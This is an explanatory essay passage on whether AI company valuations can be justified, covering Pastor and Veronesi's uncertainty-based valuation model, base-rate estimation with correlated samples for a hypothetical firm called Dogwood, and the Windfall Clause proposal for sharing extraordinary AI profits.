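The same uncertainty affects the calculation for AI. Damodaran puts the combined price of AI businesses at $5 trillion or more. To justify that price with an average profit margin of 20%, they would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion in ten years. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the whole generative-AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 25-fold, or 38% a year for a decade, which few industries have done. But if AI revenue kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI considers possible for the leading developers, it would reach $5 trillion in about three years.

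### Can uncertainty justify a high price?

Pastor and Veronesi argue that high prices can be reasonable when nobody knows how fast companies will grow. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year and buyers require 10% a year. If the dividend grows at a steady rate forever, then:

price = next dividend / (required return − growth rate)

At 4% growth, the share is worth $16.67. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 8%, the average is still 4%, but the share is worth $10 at 0% and $50 at 8%, for an average of $30. Uncertainty raises the price because growth compounds, so fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

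The same reasoning changes the estimate for Dogwood. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will be worth $30 trillion in ten years. Justifying the $2 trillion price then takes only a further 23% chance of $8 trillion, so the total chance of winning needed falls from 62% to 33%. If the forecaster still puts the total chance of winning at 29% but assigns 10 of those percentage points to the $30 trillion outcome, Dogwood is worth about $1.9 trillion, almost its full price. The decision to buy then depends mostly on whether a 10% chance of $30 trillion is realistic. No company has ever been worth nearly that much, so there is no base rate for that outcome.

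Pastor and Veronesi tested their argument on the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, when its companies were priced at 8.55 times their book value (recorded assets minus debts). They assumed that investors expected these companies to earn three percentage points a year more on their capital than other companies for about 20 years. If investors had been certain of that advantage, the model would have priced the companies at only 4.87 times book value. The model matched the actual price when the uncertainty around the three points had a standard deviation of 3.38 points. It then predicted that Nasdaq prices would swing by about 47% a year, close to the 41% to 47% observed in 2000.

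By the same method, Yahoo's share price was consistent with a chance of only 1 in 152 that the company would become as profitable as Microsoft had been, which Pastor and Veronesi considered plausible. They also offer an explanation for the crash that does not depend on a change in investors' mood. Nasdaq companies' return on capital fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Under the model, investors who updated their expectations after that fall would have cut prices by about half. Prices relative to assets did fall by about half that year.

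The argument relies heavily on the best outcomes. In one illustration, a share costs 50 times its annual dividend and buyers require a return of 20% a year. Dividends would have to grow 18% a year to justify that price if growth were certain, but an average of 13% is enough if it is uncertain. The possible growth rates extend almost to 20%, where the formula gives an infinite price, and the top tenth of the range supplies about two-thirds of the share's value. In the full model, competition eventually ends the extra profits, which prevents infinite prices, but high prices still depend on a small chance of enormous success.

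Large price swings are also weak evidence that investors were reasoning carefully, because a mania would produce them too. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally and claim only that the prices do not prove it. Cremers and Yan later tested the argument and questioned it. In *Uncertainty and Valuations* (2016), Pastor and Veronesi disputed that test but agreed that the measurement problem needs more thought.

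Uncertainty about which company will win cannot justify the prices of Dogwood and its three rivals, because a better chance for one means a worse chance for the others. Only the chance of a much larger overall market could justify all four prices, and that chance may shrink as people learn more. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI and concludes that share prices should fall relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

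### How far to trust the estimate

Ten winners among 50 companies is a small sample. Even if the companies' fates were independent, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 11% to 33% for the base rate. But technology companies tend to rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two companies, a sample of n companies is worth only this many independent ones:

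n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Fifty companies whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as five independent companies. One winner in five is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 4% to 62%. Adding more dot-coms would barely help, since they all went through the same crash. The forecaster needs data from more booms, but few past booms resemble the current one.

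People can also reasonably disagree about which past companies to use. With the same evidence about Dogwood, a list with a base rate of 10% would give an estimate of 15%, and a list with a base rate of 35% would give 46%. Choosing the list before looking at the results prevents a forecaster from picking the one that gives the most convenient answer. It does not settle which list is best, so reporting the whole range is more honest than reporting 29% alone.

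AI may also have no close precedent, since it appears to be speeding up its own development. A forecaster can therefore give some probability to outcomes that no past company reached, such as Dogwood's $30 trillion. That probability is a judgement, and the forecaster should report it separately so that others can see how much the estimate depends on it.

### Promising to share a windfall before anyone wins

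The difficulty of naming the winner in advance makes possible an unusual kind of agreement. Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits on a scale that no company has yet earned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out how it might operate. Their illustrative version resembles an income tax:

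| Part of yearly profit, relative to world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one hypothetical example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. It would give away nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total would be $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

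In 2020, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything under these rules. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of world output, so it would now owe a little over $1 billion annually. Even if Dogwood reached its $30 trillion outcome, it would probably fall short of the 20% bracket. At a valuation of 25 times annual profit, it would earn $1.2 trillion a year, about 1% of today's world output and less than 1% of a larger future economy.

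The promise has a low expected cost as long as success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in today's money. The more usual way of discounting, used in the Dogwood example, gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, but a large technology company could afford it.

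If the chance rose to 50%, the expected cost would be 50 times as high, and it would keep rising as the payments came closer. A company that expected a windfall would therefore have a strong reason to refuse, while one with no hope of a windfall could sign at almost no cost. If companies joined only after the race was nearly over, the clause might raise no money even if many of them signed.

The clause also needs to cover all the serious competitors. If Dogwood signed and its three equally strong rivals did not, the clause would have only a 25% chance of applying to the winner. The chance could fall further, because investors might prefer rivals that keep all their profits. To address this problem, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could pay in shares instead of cash, with later investors ranking ahead of the recipients. They write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if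 it would unavoidably give companies and investors bad incentives.

Even a promise from every current competitor would not cover companies that do not exist yet. Facebook, for example, did not exist in 2000. A tax could cover new companies automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues also support taxes, but point out that national governments would spend most of the money on their own citizens.

Companies can also abandon early promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said that anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, when investors valued it at about $500 billion, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. O'Keefe and colleagues want the Windfall Clause to be a binding contract with an outside recipient that could sue if a company refused to pay.
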